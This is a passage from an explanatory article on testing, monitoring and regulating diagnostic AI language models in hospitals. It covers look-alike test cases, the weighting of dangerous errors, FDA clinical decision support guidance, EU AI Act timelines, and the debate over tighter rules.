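The doctor should probably also leave their list of suspected diagnoses out of the first prompt, since an incomplete list made most of the models in one experiment less accurate. But the case details can still reveal what the doctor suspects. The sample summary in the 5R's article mentions three days of antibiotics and diuretics, which suggests that the doctors suspected pneumonia and heart failure. The doctor can't leave the treatment out, because the patient's failure to improve on it is evidence.

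If writing a list takes two minutes and the final pause takes one, a doctor with 15 patients would spend 45 minutes a day on the method. Using it only for three puzzling patients would take nine minutes. But premature closure happens when a case does not seem puzzling, and a doctor who is sure of influenza will not think to use the method. A quicker habit would be to write down the leading diagnosis and one dangerous alternative for every patient before opening the model.

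### What a hospital can test beforehand

Other hospitals could copy the method Liu and colleagues used to study dangerous errors. Twenty-eight emergency physicians submitted 73 difficult cases from their own hospital. The team rejected 19 because they lacked information, had no confirmed diagnosis or duplicated another case. It also excluded cases from public exam databases, which a model might have memorised. It tested each remaining case more than once, in separate sessions at least 24 hours apart.

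The two physicians who scored the answers agreed only moderately on the total scores, but both independently confirmed 41 of the 44 dangerous answers. The team did not test its own doctors, who might have remembered the cases from conferences. A hospital that wants to compare AI with doctors would need doctors from elsewhere.

Difficult cases alone won't show whether a model can separate similar diseases. For that, a hospital could write several versions of one case and change only the discriminating findings:

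| Chest X-ray | Calves | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltrate | Both normal | Pneumonia first, embolism still on the list |
| Clear | One swollen | Embolism first, with an urgent CT scan |
| Not done | Not examined | Both diseases, and a request for the missing findings |
| Infiltrate | One swollen | Possibly both diseases, with an urgent CT scan |

The model should pass only if it answers all four versions correctly. A model that always answers "pneumonia" gets the first version right and fails the others. The last version detects models that treat the two diseases as mutually exclusive.

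The hospital should also count dangerous errors separately. Suppose model A makes ten errors, one of them dangerous, and model B makes six, three of them dangerous. If a dangerous error counts as much as *w* minor ones, A's errors add up to 9 + *w* and B's to 3 + 3*w*. Model A is safer when *w* is greater than 3, even though it makes more errors. Since people will disagree about *w*, the hospital should publish the numbers of dangerous and minor errors for each model.

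After every model update, the hospital should run the same cases again, but a small test will detect only large changes. A hospital would need roughly 375 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dangerous answers from 2% to 6%. Liu and colleagues had 162 per model, and repeated answers to one case are not independent. Reading every answer that changed on the look-alike cases may reveal more than comparing the totals.

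### What it can monitor afterwards

Once the model is in use, the hospital can record the doctor's diagnosis before and after the model's answer, along with the model's version. Reviewers can then work backwards from confirmed diagnoses. For every patient with a confirmed embolism, for example, they would check what the doctor and the model had suggested at any visit in the previous two weeks. This would find errors that nobody reported to the hospital or to a network such as ECRI's. The hospital should also review a random sample of cases in which the doctor and the model agreed, and count the scans prompted by the model that found nothing.

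Monitoring outcomes reveals problems slowly. If a hospital sees 200 embolisms a year and its doctors miss 20% of them, it will have about ten misses a quarter. Chance alone would produce 15 or more misses in about one quarter out of twelve. Monitoring therefore cannot replace the test after each update.

### When US law treats the software as a medical device

In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exclusion in guidance from January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to an accompanying presentation, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), software must meet four conditions to escape regulation as a device:

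- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as hourly oxygen readings.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with options and does not issue a specific diagnosis or directive.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

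The same assistant for the feverish woman's doctor could therefore fall on either side of the line:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Ranks possible diagnoses from her symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Gives one diagnosis from the same data because the alternatives are "highly improbable" | Fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
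| Reads her chest X-ray itself | A device |
| Raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition | A device |

The second row is new. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it went beyond the statute. The FDA then changed the guidance without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as unusual for changes of this size.

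Urgency still matters under the fourth condition, because a hurried doctor has less time to check. A ranked list that is exempt in an outpatient clinic might count as a device in an emergency department. The exemption covers only tools for professionals, not patients.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including language models. The agency asked for views on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, but the paper does not change the law.

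### Duties and dates in the European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers diagnostic software, and an independent body must assess most of it before sale. Makers must supply clinical evidence, monitor their products and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that a political agreement in May 2026 kept AI medical devices in this category. Hospitals that use such systems will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee them, monitor them and keep logs.

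Most of these AI Act duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. The main dates for diagnostic software are now:

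| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Makers and hospitals must support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level |
| August 2027 | The Commission must publish guidelines and specify where device law can replace duties under the AI Act |
| End of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class | Older devices lose their transitional exemption from the Medical Device Regulation |
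| August 2, 2028 | The high-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the last date, which is a year later than originally planned. Products already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless their design changes significantly. This could give makers a reason to keep an ageing language model, since replacing it might count as a significant change.

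The date could also lose much of its importance. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed revising the device rules and changing how the AI Act lists them. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that this would remove medical devices from the Act. TÜV-Verband represents testing companies, which have an interest in more testing. The revision was still a proposal in September 2026, according to RAPS's *Convergence* (2026), a report from a conference of regulatory specialists.

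### Can a clinician really review the basis?

The American exemption and the European duty of human oversight both rest on the assumption that a clinician can examine a suggestion and reject it if it is wrong. This is realistic for a simple tool such as the revised Geneva score, because a doctor can add up the points and see why a patient is at high risk of embolism. A language model instead gives a written explanation, which may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Liu and colleagues note that open-ended text makes it harder to apply the legal distinction between software a clinician can review and software that needs stricter control.

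A doctor can still check whether the AI's explanation fits the patient, but this check is least reliable for similar diseases, because a wrong diagnosis also fits most of the findings.

The FDA takes automation bias into account. It recommends that makers describe the software's method, data and test results, and show what is unknown about the patient. But these recommendations do not include a test of whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes. If a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, doctors who catch 80% of the errors miss two, while those who catch 20% miss eight.

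The presentation illustrates the policy on single diagnoses with examples but does not define how improbable the alternatives must be, and in practice the software may determine this. If a model wrongly rates embolism as improbable, it will present pneumonia alone, just when the doctor most needs to see the alternative. However, a list is not always safer. In the radiology experiment with GPT-4, doctors followed a wrong first diagnosis more often when it headed a list of five, though the errors differed between formats.

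### For and against tighter rules

The best argument for tighter rules is that doctors who do not notice a model's errors will not report them or stop using the product. Small hospitals also can't afford to build hundreds of test cases, whereas a maker could build them once for all its customers. Liu and colleagues want regulators' assessments to routinely include tests of error types and of consistency across repeated answers.

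Opponents warn that delay can also cause harm. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports judging devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients. There is some support for this concern in Europe. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* summarises an EU evaluation which indicates that the device rules have improved safety, but at high and often disproportionate cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing these requirements only delays the problem.

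Delaying the use of AI can also harm patients, because doctors without it make many diagnostic errors. In the dermatology experiment, physicians corrected far more errors than they introduced after seeing the AI's advice. Taken at face value, this result implies that a ban would have left more errors than it prevented. Strict rules might also push doctors towards general chatbots that nobody has assessed for diagnosis.

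Some proposals fall between these positions. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes one from former FDA head Scott Gottlieb, who wants a separate framework for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. Another option is to keep the exemption for differential lists but require makers to show, on pairs of similar cases, how often doctors catch the software's errors. This would cost far less than a trial with hundreds of thousands of patients, and it would test the assumption behind the exemption.
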